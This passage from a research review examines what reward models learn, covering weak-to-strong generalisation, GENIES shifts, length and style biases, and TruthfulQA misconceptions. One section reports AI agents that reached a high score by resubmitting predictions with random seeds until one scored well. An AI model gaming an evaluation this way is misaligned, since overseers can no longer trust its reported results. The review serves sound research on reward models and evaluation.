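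Other proofs describe how a student can outperform its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple model that a student can learn easy features of a task from the teacher and use its own pretraining to learn hard ones that the teacher cannot capture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward model training, but assumes that pretraining has already encoded in the student which directions in its internal space matter for each task. The dispute is over whether real networks encode this for subjects where people err.

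### Weak-to-strong results for reward models

The PGR of about 10% on preference data shows that students had trouble recovering human preferences from a small model's imitation of them. This is only indirect evidence against the optimistic view, because the "true" labels in that task were human preferences. A student with a PGR of 100% would match a model trained directly on those preferences, and reproducing a misconception the raters shared would count as a success. One possible reason for the low figure is that preference mixes accuracy with tone, length and helpfulness, and so corresponds to no single feature in the network. Burns and colleagues leave the cause open.

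In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), Le, Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and six datasets of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. Supervisor models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters labelled data for student models with 8 billion. With plain fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor on held-out examples from the same dataset in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and model family. It also beat the supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, by up to 5.8 percentage points.

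Le and colleagues nevertheless describe this transfer as fragile. The students averaged 1.0 point below the ceiling on their own dataset but 6.4 points below it on others. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from using the supervisor's labels instead of the originals, so the supervisor's errors explain little of the larger shortfall. This suggests that the students had learned something specific to each dataset.

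To counter this, Le and colleagues penalised the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3-Preference then beat its supervisor by 8.2 points on another helpfulness dataset, up from 1.5 without the penalty. This fits the claim that pretraining produces broadly useful features that fine-tuning can damage. But a Qwen student trained with the same penalty on the same data scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on that other dataset. The datasets also differ in several ways, and Le and colleagues do not claim to have shown that damaged representations are the sole cause.

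Other methods can achieve much higher recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 within five days. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying random seeds until one scored well. The figure may therefore overstate how well the methods work on new data.

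One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, deals directly with patterned errors. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with features such as its confidence, and gives more weight to the strong model's own preference between the two answers where the supervisor seems unreliable. Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data and gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of extracting them would have helped. The method would also fail where the strong model shared its supervisor's misconception.

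### Training on easy questions

Another way to reduce the effect of rater errors is to collect labels only on easy questions, where people are mostly right, and rely on the model to generalise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested this by comparing models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. On hard test questions, training on easy data closed 70–100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and training on hard data. It could do better than training on hard data when labels for hard questions were noisier or more expensive. The benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training questions. The models may also have memorised some of the hard answers during pretraining.

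*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to reward models for mathematics. It trained one type to predict whether a whole solution was correct, another to predict whether each step was correct, and a third on both kinds of label. A reward model trained on easy problems can score solutions to hard ones without being given the correct answers, which an automatic check of the final answer requires. Because the labels recorded correctness, the work tests how far a learned standard of correctness transfers. It provides little evidence about reward models trained on labels that contain human raters' mistakes.

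Burns and colleagues had less success with easy-to-hard training in chess. They fine-tuned models on puzzles with low difficulty ratings, in some runs 800 or below, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. Fine-tuning improved average accuracy across all puzzles, but accuracy on the hard ones stayed the same or fell slightly. The wider literature is also divided. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites other work in which hard training data gave better results, and notes that many earlier studies split questions only coarsely into easy and hard or used simple tasks such as multiplying digits.

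Using only easy questions also does little to keep misconceptions out of the labels, because people are often confident about things that are false. A rater asked to label only questions with obvious answers might well include the one about the Great Wall and mark the wrong answer as clearly better.

### Training with no labels at all

If the labels only point to something the network already represents, they might be unnecessary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed extracting answers without labels so that human evaluators' mistakes could not affect them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) extended the idea with an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. It then fine-tunes the model on these labels. An assistant based on Claude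 4 Sonnet and trained this way, without human labels, performed comparably to a version trained with human supervision.

This strongly supports the claim that pretrained networks contain most of what a reward model needs, but it is weaker support for the claim that training will single out truth. Answers that follow popular belief are also largely consistent and easy to predict from one another, so an algorithm that searches for coherent answers could select those instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks do not represent the difficulties developers are likely to face on tasks beyond human supervision. It therefore tests unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on more demanding data, including questions where some other feature is more prominent than truth, as may well be the case with diagnostic pairs.

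### What the view predicts on diagnostic pairs

On this view, a reward model trained on ordinary preferences should usually score the correct answer in a diagnostic pair above the other one, provided the underlying network can tell the two apart. Researchers can check that condition by tuning another copy of the network on similar pairs with correct labels. If the copy reaches 90% accuracy, the reward model should come close to 90% too, even though it learned from people who would have chosen the other answer.

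PGR can mislead when raters get every pair wrong, because the supervisor's accuracy is then zero and PGR is just the reward model's accuracy divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, a model that guessed at random would have a PGR of 0.56, which would be impressive on an ordinary benchmark. Only accuracy well above 50% would favour the optimistic view. The reward model that Clymer and colleagues tested on the Cognitive Reflection Test fell far below that even though the ceiling was 100%, so the prediction fails badly in at least one case.

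The view also predicts that larger reward models will do better on diagnostic pairs if errors remain harder to imitate than truth, just as larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. If larger networks instead become better at predicting what people believe, accuracy could fall with size even as the networks' knowledge of the subject improves. Accuracy should also be lowest on misconceptions that recur often in the preference data, because learning those errors most improves a model's predictions of that data.

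## The view that reward models learn neither

A reward model could match most preference labels without tracking correctness or predicting anyone's approval. The better answer in a comparison is usually also more fluent, more polite and closer to what a competent person would write on a web page, so a network that scored those qualities would seldom disagree with a rater. On this view, the reward model learns to score features that are prominent either in the pretrained network or on the surface of an answer.

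This view comes mainly from the GENIES study, which Clymer and colleagues published in November 2023. They worked mostly with LLaMA-30B, which is far weaker than current models, so their figures are for an early generation of reward models.

### Extreme and probing shifts

Clymer and colleagues sorted their 69 shifts into eight categories. Six contain "extreme" shifts, where the source and target data differ greatly, for example in difficulty, language or the skill required. The other two contain probing shifts. One tests for unwanted personas, such as a character who makes typically human mistakes or wants a reward, and the other tests for spurious cues, such as length, that accompany good answers in the source data.

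The researchers gave LLaMA-30B a randomly initialised scoring head and fine-tuned it on about 650 examples at a time. They got many of the answers by asking ChatGPT for bad answers that were hard to recognise as bad. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels. Most labels recorded whether an answer followed its instruction, rather than which answer a crowd of raters had liked. The study is therefore closer to training on error-free labels than to training on ordinary preference data.

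The model generalised well across extreme shifts, averaging about 85%, but averaged only 53% across probing shifts, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. In one extreme shift, after training on Python problems, its accuracy on US history questions was 87% of what it reached when tuned on history questions directly. The equivalent figure was 75% from easy to hard visual puzzles, and 96% from normal Python to a version with altered syntax. The poor results on probing shifts suggest that, despite this, the model had not learned to judge whether an answer does what the instruction asks.

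### Paid disobedience and requested errors

One probing target uses prompts that offer a reward for disobeying an instruction. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Other prompts offer rewards such as a free personal trainer. Clymer and colleagues report that reward models trained on everyday instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient answer higher, and they count this among the most egregious failures. However, their figures imply an accuracy of about 50%, against 92% after tuning on prompts of this kind. The untuned language model gave the obedient answer the higher probability 48% of the time. The reward models therefore had no consistent preference for disobedience, and training had hardly changed how often the network favoured the obedient answer.

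The result was much more one-sided when prompts posed a science question and asked for a wrong answer. A reward model trained on the same data preferred the requested wrong answer only about 10% of the time, although tuning on such prompts raised this to 95%. A reward model trained on Python problems preferred it 42% of the time.

A rater who had asked for a wrong answer would approve of one, so a reward model that predicted this rater's approval would have chosen it. The model favoured the accurate answer instead, which counts against approval-predicting, at least in a form that takes the request into account. The result may not be evidence of correctness-tracking either, because the untuned language model also assigned the accurate answer a higher probability in 82% of these pairs. Reward models trained in the same way also fell well short of their ability on common misconceptions, where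 the accurate answer may be the less familiar one. A preference for familiar answers would explain both this shortfall and the model's choice of accurate answers.

Clymer and colleagues measure success by instruction-following, which they define as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction under any commonsense reading of it. A request for a wrong answer therefore calls for a false one. They also tried a variant aimed at truth, which adds a question about whether the answer follows the instruction, then "Yes" or "No", and looks for a direction in the network's activations that separates the true verdict from the false one. This variant was competitive with their other methods but did not beat the best of them, so aiming at truth alone did not solve the problem.

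### What the untuned model already favours

To examine familiarity more closely, Clymer and colleagues compared each reward model with a baseline they call the zero-shot policy. It involves no reward training and simply prefers whichever answer the untuned language model finds more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is the average log-probability per token:

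$$L(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Averaging keeps long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, $e^{-L}$, which is low for predictable text. If the language model gives every token in an answer a probability of one quarter, the answer's perplexity is 4.

Across the shifts, the untuned model's zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained reward model's accuracy. The two models agreed on 70% of target examples, while the reward model was right on only 66%, so its choices matched the untuned model's more often than they matched the correct answers. For comparison, two scorers that were each right 66% of the time and made unrelated errors would agree on about 55% of examples.

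This is puzzling because a scoring head with random initial weights has no built-in tendency to score probable text higher. If the developers reversed the labels, the scores would reverse too. Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations.

A reward model that tracked truth and one that tracked predicted human approval would both fail on questions the network cannot judge. Lack of ability does not seem to explain the failures, though, because LLaMA-30B came close to 100% on most targets after tuning on them, and this measure of ability had almost no correlation (below 0.07) with how well the reward models generalised.

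Another possibility is that the reward model learns to use low perplexity as a cue. There are fewer ways to get an answer right than wrong, so right answers tend to be more predictable. Choosing the more predictable answer gave 78% accuracy on the source data for extreme shifts and 67% for probing shifts. If reward models were learning this cue, those trained where it worked best should have shared the most errors with the zero-shot policy. But the correlation was weak, at 0.2.

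A further experiment used source data in which the more predictable answer was mostly wrong. A reward model that learned to use predictability as a cue from this data would favour improbable answers, so its accuracy should be high where the zero-shot policy's was low. Instead, the correlation between the two accuracies disappeared. Clymer and colleagues don't treat this as decisive, because some of the datasets were narrow and their preferred answers often repeated the same words, which the models may have learned to detect.

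Clymer and colleagues' tentative explanation is salience. Fine-tuning may more easily pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and answers with those features also tend to be probable. This fits the disappearance of the correlation, because training would have to settle on something else once the source data ruled those features out. But nobody measured salience before training, so almost any feature that a reward model turns out to use could be called salient afterwards. Clymer and colleagues also describe their evidence as weak.

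Perplexity also does not explain some errors. On the Cognitive Reflection Test questions described earlier, the reward model favoured the correct answer much less often than the untuned model did. Training on pattern puzzles had therefore strengthened the preference for the tempting answer.

Reliance on length was harder to train away. In one shift, the preferred answers were always the shorter ones in the source data and the longer ones in the target data. The reward model went on choosing by length even when 10% of its training examples came from the target. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions before abandoning the rule. The optimistic view relies on exceptions being hard to learn, but here the model appears to have memorised them easily enough to keep a bad rule.

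### Larger models

On extreme shifts, larger reward models generalised better, and their accuracy rose faster than the zero-shot policy's. On probing shifts, average accuracy did not improve with size. The larger reward models also shared a greater proportion of their errors with the zero-shot policy, whereas Clymer and colleagues expected a smaller proportion if scale made reward models less dependent on perplexity.

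The probing shifts do not support the optimistic prediction that larger reward models will do better on diagnostic pairs, although many of these shifts concern things other than human error. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters. The pattern of successes and failures was stable within that range, and each smaller model's accuracy across the shifts correlated with LLaMA-30B's at 0.74 to 0.95.

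### Wording and meaning

How far a reward model depends on exact wording varies with how it computes its score. A popular alternative to RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable. The trained model $\pi$ can then act as an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

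$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and scalar reward models on five kinds of unfamiliar data. The implicit models lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolated a likely cause. They trained reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, marking four agreeing answers as preferred and four disagreeing answers as rejected. Scalar and implicit reward models both learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the scalar models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2% because they almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement.

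The difference follows from how one training step changes the score of a new answer $\bar{y}$. If only the scoring head of a scalar model learns, and $h$ stands for the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

A new answer's score rises if the network represents it as more similar to the preferred answer than to the rejected one, whatever words it contains. In an implicit reward model, the change in score also depends on which tokens the answers share. For example, training that makes "agree" more probable after "I" must make other continuations less probable, including "concur", even though the two words mean the same thing.

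Scalar models had a smaller advantage on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit models on general chat preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models were more robust when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, though they also lost some accuracy. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

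These findings make it unlikely that scalar reward models fail mainly because they match words. The models generalise to whatever the pretrained network represents as similar to their training examples. When a question involves a common misconception, this helps only if the network represents the true answer as more similar to the correct answers in the training data than the popular false answer is. It would do harm if the network represented familiar claims as similar whether or not they were true.

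### Length, position and house style

Newer reward models still respond to superficial features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leading model on a standard leaderboard. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, it paired an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 185 words), and then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, performed at chance on the first comparison but usually chose the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer ones became less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

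If raters like thorough answers, that could explain why the older model favoured padding, but not why the newer ones penalised it. Approval is even less likely to explain why accuracy varied by between 2% and 28% depending on where the correct option appeared in a list.

To properly distinguish a reward model's reliance on a surface cue from its prediction of human approval, researchers need people to judge the same pairs of answers as the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's choices with those of preference models on pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as extra, redundant phrases. It traces the models' departures from human preference to features that appear unevenly in the preferred and rejected answers in training data, and suggests that standard training magnifies these small imbalances.

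Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then subtracted the median of the other models from each model's figure, to separate how well an answer suited that model from how predictable it was in general. The correlations with reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. By a rough measure, style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and between 4% and 16% in the strongest cases. Some of this could reflect quality, because the comparison did not control for it and some language models may assign higher probability to better answers.

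### What reward models inherit

If pretraining determines which features are salient, reward models built on different language models should score answers differently even after training on the same labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that, of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while the one based on Llama favoured "Freedom".

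When ten leading reward models were tested on 27 positively worded prompts, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The order reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as ones about the worst thing ever, which is consistent with the same leanings. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning.

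Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. When they varied the amount of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others even with that much data.

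Two reward models that predicted the same raters perfectly would give the same ranking, so at least one model in each mismatched pair was doing something else. This is strong evidence that predicting approval doesn't fully describe what reward models learn. However, the questions have no correct answer and the responses were mostly single words, so the results don't show whether a base model's leanings also decide between a true claim and a popular false one. That may depend on how many of the labels bear on that choice.

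### Is it a taste for predictable text?

Studies of language models used as judges offer another test, although most of these judges are prompted and have no trained scoring head. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favour answers from their own model family and assign those answers about twice the probability per token. Controlling for this difference reduces the measured family preference by 61%, but whether predictability causes the preference remains unresolved.

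Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found little sign of a general preference for predictable text. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and had the model from each stage judge 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. Preference training and the fine-tuning before it made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly affected their judgements. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point on the best estimate, although growth of up to about 5 points was possible for the most unequal pairs. One family slightly preferred predictable stories from the start, and the other did not.

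Stories have no right answer, so this doesn't rule out an effect on factual questions. It fits the weak correlation of 0.2 that Clymer and colleagues found when they tested perplexity as a learned cue. Reward models may share errors with the untuned language model because both use the same features, without responding to predictability itself.

### A typical author and a rater

A reward model that favours what a typical author would write is easy to mistake for one that predicts what a rater would approve, because raters also favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers were matched on correctness. A perfect predictor of those annotators would therefore favour typical text too.

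The $100 prompts could in principle distinguish a reward model that imitates authors from one that predicts raters' approval. The money goes to whoever writes the answer, so a person writing it might well disobey to get it, whereas a rater gains nothing from the disobedience. A consistent preference for the disobedient answer would suggest that the reward model imitates authors, but accuracy near 50% is too ambiguous to show this.

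Factual pairs can distinguish these kinds of reward model more clearly if researchers know both what raters believe and what is common in text. The table shows which answer each kind should prefer.

| True answer compared with | Correctness-tracking | Approval-predicting | Favouring typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood common in text that raters believe | True | False | False |
| A falsehood common in text that raters recognise | True | True | False |
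| A falsehood rare in text that raters accept | True | False | True |

For the second row, the raters might be astronomers judging the claim about the Great Wall. For the third, an answer might contain a mistake deep in a long calculation, which raters overlook but the untuned language model gives a low probability.

Researchers could also change the raters and keep the base model. They would train one reward model on labels from people who hold many popular misconceptions and another on labels from people who hold few, then test both on misconceptions that neither set of labels covers. If the first model preferred more of the falsehoods, it would have learned something about its raters. If both preferred the same ones, the base model would be the more likely source. Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the labels instead. A test that includes only misconceptions common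 both online and among raters falls in the first row, where a wrong choice fits both explanations.

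## What reward models do with common human misconceptions

Misconceptions are useful for testing reward models because many people believe them and reference works have already corrected them. Researchers first train a reward model on a subject that people judge reliably, such as short programs that either work or contain a bug, and leave out all questions to which many people believe a false answer. They then test the model on those questions. A model that tracks correctness should choose the true answers, while one that predicts approval should choose the popular false ones.

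### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat false claims that are common in human writing. They call these claims imitative falsehoods, because a model that imitates its training text well will give them a high probability. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

Lin and colleagues began with questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions, which they did not test on the model. More than half of the questions are therefore in the benchmark partly because a language model got them wrong. The researchers did not measure how many people hold each false belief.

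One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, while the reference answer, based on Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, is that nothing in particular happens. These answers can distinguish a reward model that favours truth from one that predicts human approval only if most raters would prefer the arthritis answer, which is plausible but has not been measured.

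Other questions are less likely to mislead raters. For example, GPT-3 also answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, and that a reasonable defence against a vampire is to invite it in and stake it. When Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, the researcher disagreed with their labels on only 7. A reward model that perfectly predicted this person's choices would have scored 93% on those pairs without tracking correctness. Ordinary raters working quickly would probably make more mistakes.

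### A score of 58.8%

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues trained a LLaMA-30B reward model on Python problems and tested it on pairs of TruthfulQA answers. It preferred the true answer 58.8% of the time. The untuned language model was right 40.7% of the time zero-shot, and a model tuned on the target data was right 93.9% of the time. The published figures imply that a reward model trained on everyday instructions and exam questions did slightly better than the code-trained one, at about 64%.

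The zero-shot policy's low accuracy is unsurprising, since Lin and colleagues looked for false answers that are common in text. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 58.8% after training on code. Random guessing would score 50%, so only the 8.8 points above that might suggest that the model learned to prefer true claims. Those points are unlikely to be due to chance, because the reported accuracies match whole numbers out of 750 pairs, and if the pairs were independent, a model that guessed on all 750 would usually score between about 46% and 54%.

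To see what the figure could mean, suppose that raters would choose the false answer in every pair. Suppose also that the reward model decides a share $t$ of the pairs by truth and a share $a$ by predicted approval, and guesses on the remaining share $g$. It is right on all of the first group, none of the second and half of the third:

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \tfrac{1}{2}g, \qquad t + a + g = 1$$

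Combining the two equations gives

$$t - a = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 = 0.176$$

An accuracy of 58.8% therefore determines only the difference between the share of pairs the model decides by truth and the share it decides by approval. If the model never guesses, it decides about 59% of the pairs by truth and 41% by approval, so it often scores falsehoods higher because people believe them. If it never uses approval, it has no such tendency, and it decides about 18% by truth and guesses on the other 82%. A model that decides 40% by truth and 22% by approval, and guesses on 38%, would also score about 59%.

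The figure is even harder to interpret if raters would get some of the pairs right. A reward model that correctly predicted the raters' approval on every pair would score 58.8% if they chose the true answer in 58.8% of the pairs.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Guesses should produce gaps near zero between the two scores in each pair, so the size of the gap would help to identify them. But a large gap might still reflect an arbitrary choice, because reward models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Across the 15 shifts in Clymer and colleagues' benchmark, a fine-tuned reward model's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points.

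A more robust check would be to train the reward model twice from different random starting weights. The two copies should agree on pairs where truth or approval determines the choice, but only about half the time on pairs where the choice is random.

Researchers would also need to know what people believe about each question. They could show the same pairs to raters like those who label preference data and record how many choose the false answer. They could then compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is popular and pairs where it is unpopular. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. The largest GPT-3 model did well on the altered questions, so the form of the original questions probably hadn't misled it.

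The table shows the expected results for three idealised reward models that all score 58.8% on TruthfulQA. The first two rows assume that raters would choose the false answer in every TruthfulQA pair, so pairs with a popular correct answer would have to come from elsewhere.

| How the reward model chooses | Accuracy where the correct answer is popular | Accuracy where it is unpopular | Agreement between two trained copies |
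|---|---|---|---|
| 59% by truth, 41% by approval | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 18% by truth, 82% by guessing | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| All by approval, with raters wrong on 41% of pairs | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Even then, a preference for typical text could pass for predicted approval unless some pairs use common falsehoods that raters recognise.

### Newer language models

More recent tests of common misconceptions mostly use language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models. The largest models that Lin and colleagues originally tested were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's authors, reports that this trend has ended and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performs close to the human level. Larger models may represent popular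 beliefs better, but in newer models this no longer leads to worse answers.

The post also reports that chat models do substantially better than models that are only pretrained, even when their general capabilities are similar. If the reward models used to train the chat models had consistently favoured popular falsehoods, the chat models should have become less truthful. This is weak evidence, though, because developers combine several training methods and may have worked directly on truthfulness.

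Newer language models still tend to choose popular wrong answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 of them on multiple-choice questions and varied how popular the wrong options were. In one version with popular wrong options, about 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the popularity pattern was reversed, so lack of knowledge cannot explain those errors. However, a well-known option is not necessarily a widely held belief, and choosing among options differs from scoring them with a trained reward model.

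### Objections to TruthfulQA as a test

One objection is that a model can pick out many of TruthfulQA's true answers by their style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without the question, it told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. When they removed the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so some of this imbalance is natural.

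A fine-tuned language model can do even better using only the answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the answer choices without the questions, and it reached 83% accuracy. It may have used some real knowledge as well as style, since a claim such as "cough CPR is ineffective for heart attacks" can be recognised as true without the question. Both studies used a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. That version was released after Clymer and colleagues had run their tests, so the percentages may not apply exactly to the version they used.

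These results mainly cast doubt on the target-tuned capability of 93.9%. A copy of LLaMA-30B tuned on TruthfulQA pairs could have learned that true answers tend to contain negations, in which case the figure overstates how well it can tell true answers from false ones. The reward model trained on code could not have learned the benchmark's cues, although it may have favoured or penalised negation for other reasons. The undergraduate who checked samples of its training data for Clymer and colleagues marked 3 of 21 code examples as problematic, and in one of them the program's comments identified all the bugs.

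To test reliance on style directly, Namjoo and colleagues assembled 131 misconception questions whose false answers have the style typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right on only 26.7% of them. They then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the stylistic cues. Training on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs raised the classifier's accuracy to 45.0%, still below chance. The 131 questions would be a useful test for a reward model trained on other subjects, because an existing preference for the style of TruthfulQA's true answers would lower its accuracy instead of raising it.

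The answers may also have leaked into pretraining data, because TruthfulQA has been public since 2021 and many of its answers come from Wikipedia. The test is meant to draw on facts a network could learn from Wikipedia, such as that knuckle cracking is harmless. But if the network has memorised the benchmark's own answers, a high score is weak evidence of how its reward training generalised. Leakage is unlikely to explain much of the 58.8%, because the untuned LLaMA-30B preferred the false answers. It is a greater concern for newer models, since the authors acknowledge in their 2025 post that developers may train specifically for TruthfulQA or similar questions.

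*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. The outside researcher's 7% disagreement gives a rough idea of how many might be disputed, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes. If 7% of the reference answers were wrong, a reward model that always chose the truth would score 93%. A few questions also touch on politics, such as whether cold weather disproves global warming, and raters may disagree about these for reasons other than lack of information.

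Today's raters may also no longer share some misconceptions that were common in 2021, and raters who look up answers will avoid many of the others. When Lin and colleagues gave one person access to the internet and suggested two minutes per question, 94% of that person's answers were true. A question that raters now answer correctly no longer provides a diagnostic pair. Belief rates would therefore have to come from the same kind of raters as the training labels, and from about the same time.

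### Reward models trained on truth

Developers could avoid the problem of mistaken raters by training on labels for whether a claim is true. Lin and colleagues did this for their own benchmark by fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to classify answers as true or false. The classifier matched human verdicts on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training. But its training always included every question in the benchmark, so it could learn the right answer to each one. Its accuracy therefore shows little about how it would judge misconceptions missing from its training data.

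In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues examined how training on truth affects judgements on other subjects. They trained reward models on pairs of true and false claims from four datasets: TruthfulQA, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, a set of science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. For each dataset they used three sizes of the open model Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

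The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the difference usually grew with model size. Political content in the training data is unlikely to be the cause, because Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training.

They also considered whether true claims and left-leaning statements share a style, for instance by using fewer negations. To check, they trained a much simpler model that only learns short sequences of words. When trained on the obvious facts and falsehoods, it showed a political lean similar to that of the larger models. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs. Style may therefore explain the larger models' lean on one dataset, but the cause on the other three is unknown.

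A political lean is not good evidence that a reward model predicts approval. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences favoured left-leaning statements, which could reflect their raters' politics. But the reward models trained on truth showed a similar lean without learning from any rater's preferences.

Pretraining may have led the networks to associate accurate, textbook-like claims with left-leaning positions. On a topic such as climate change, the left-leaning statement may also agree better with the scientific evidence. That explanation works less well for labour unions and the death penalty, where disagreements are largely about values. The models trained on truth favoured the left on labour unions and the right on the death penalty. A language model wrote the political statements, and it may have written more convincingly for one side. Fulay and colleagues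 accept that their reward models may have learned peculiarities of the datasets instead of truth.

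## What reward models do with cues that trigger cognitive biases

People also misjudge answers for reasons other than mistaken beliefs. They may accept the first answer that comes to mind, or trust a claim more because it has a citation. Psychologists call these regular errors cognitive biases. Researchers can look for them in reward models by using questions whose wording invites a wrong answer. They can also take an ordinary question and add a cue to one of the answers, such as a note that most readers preferred it, without changing whether the answer is correct.

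### Questions that invite a wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. But the bat would then cost 110 cents, and the two together 120. If the ball costs $x$ cents,

$$x + (x + 100) = 110, \qquad x = 5$$

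To test a reward model, researchers pair "5 cents" with "10 cents" and see which it scores higher.

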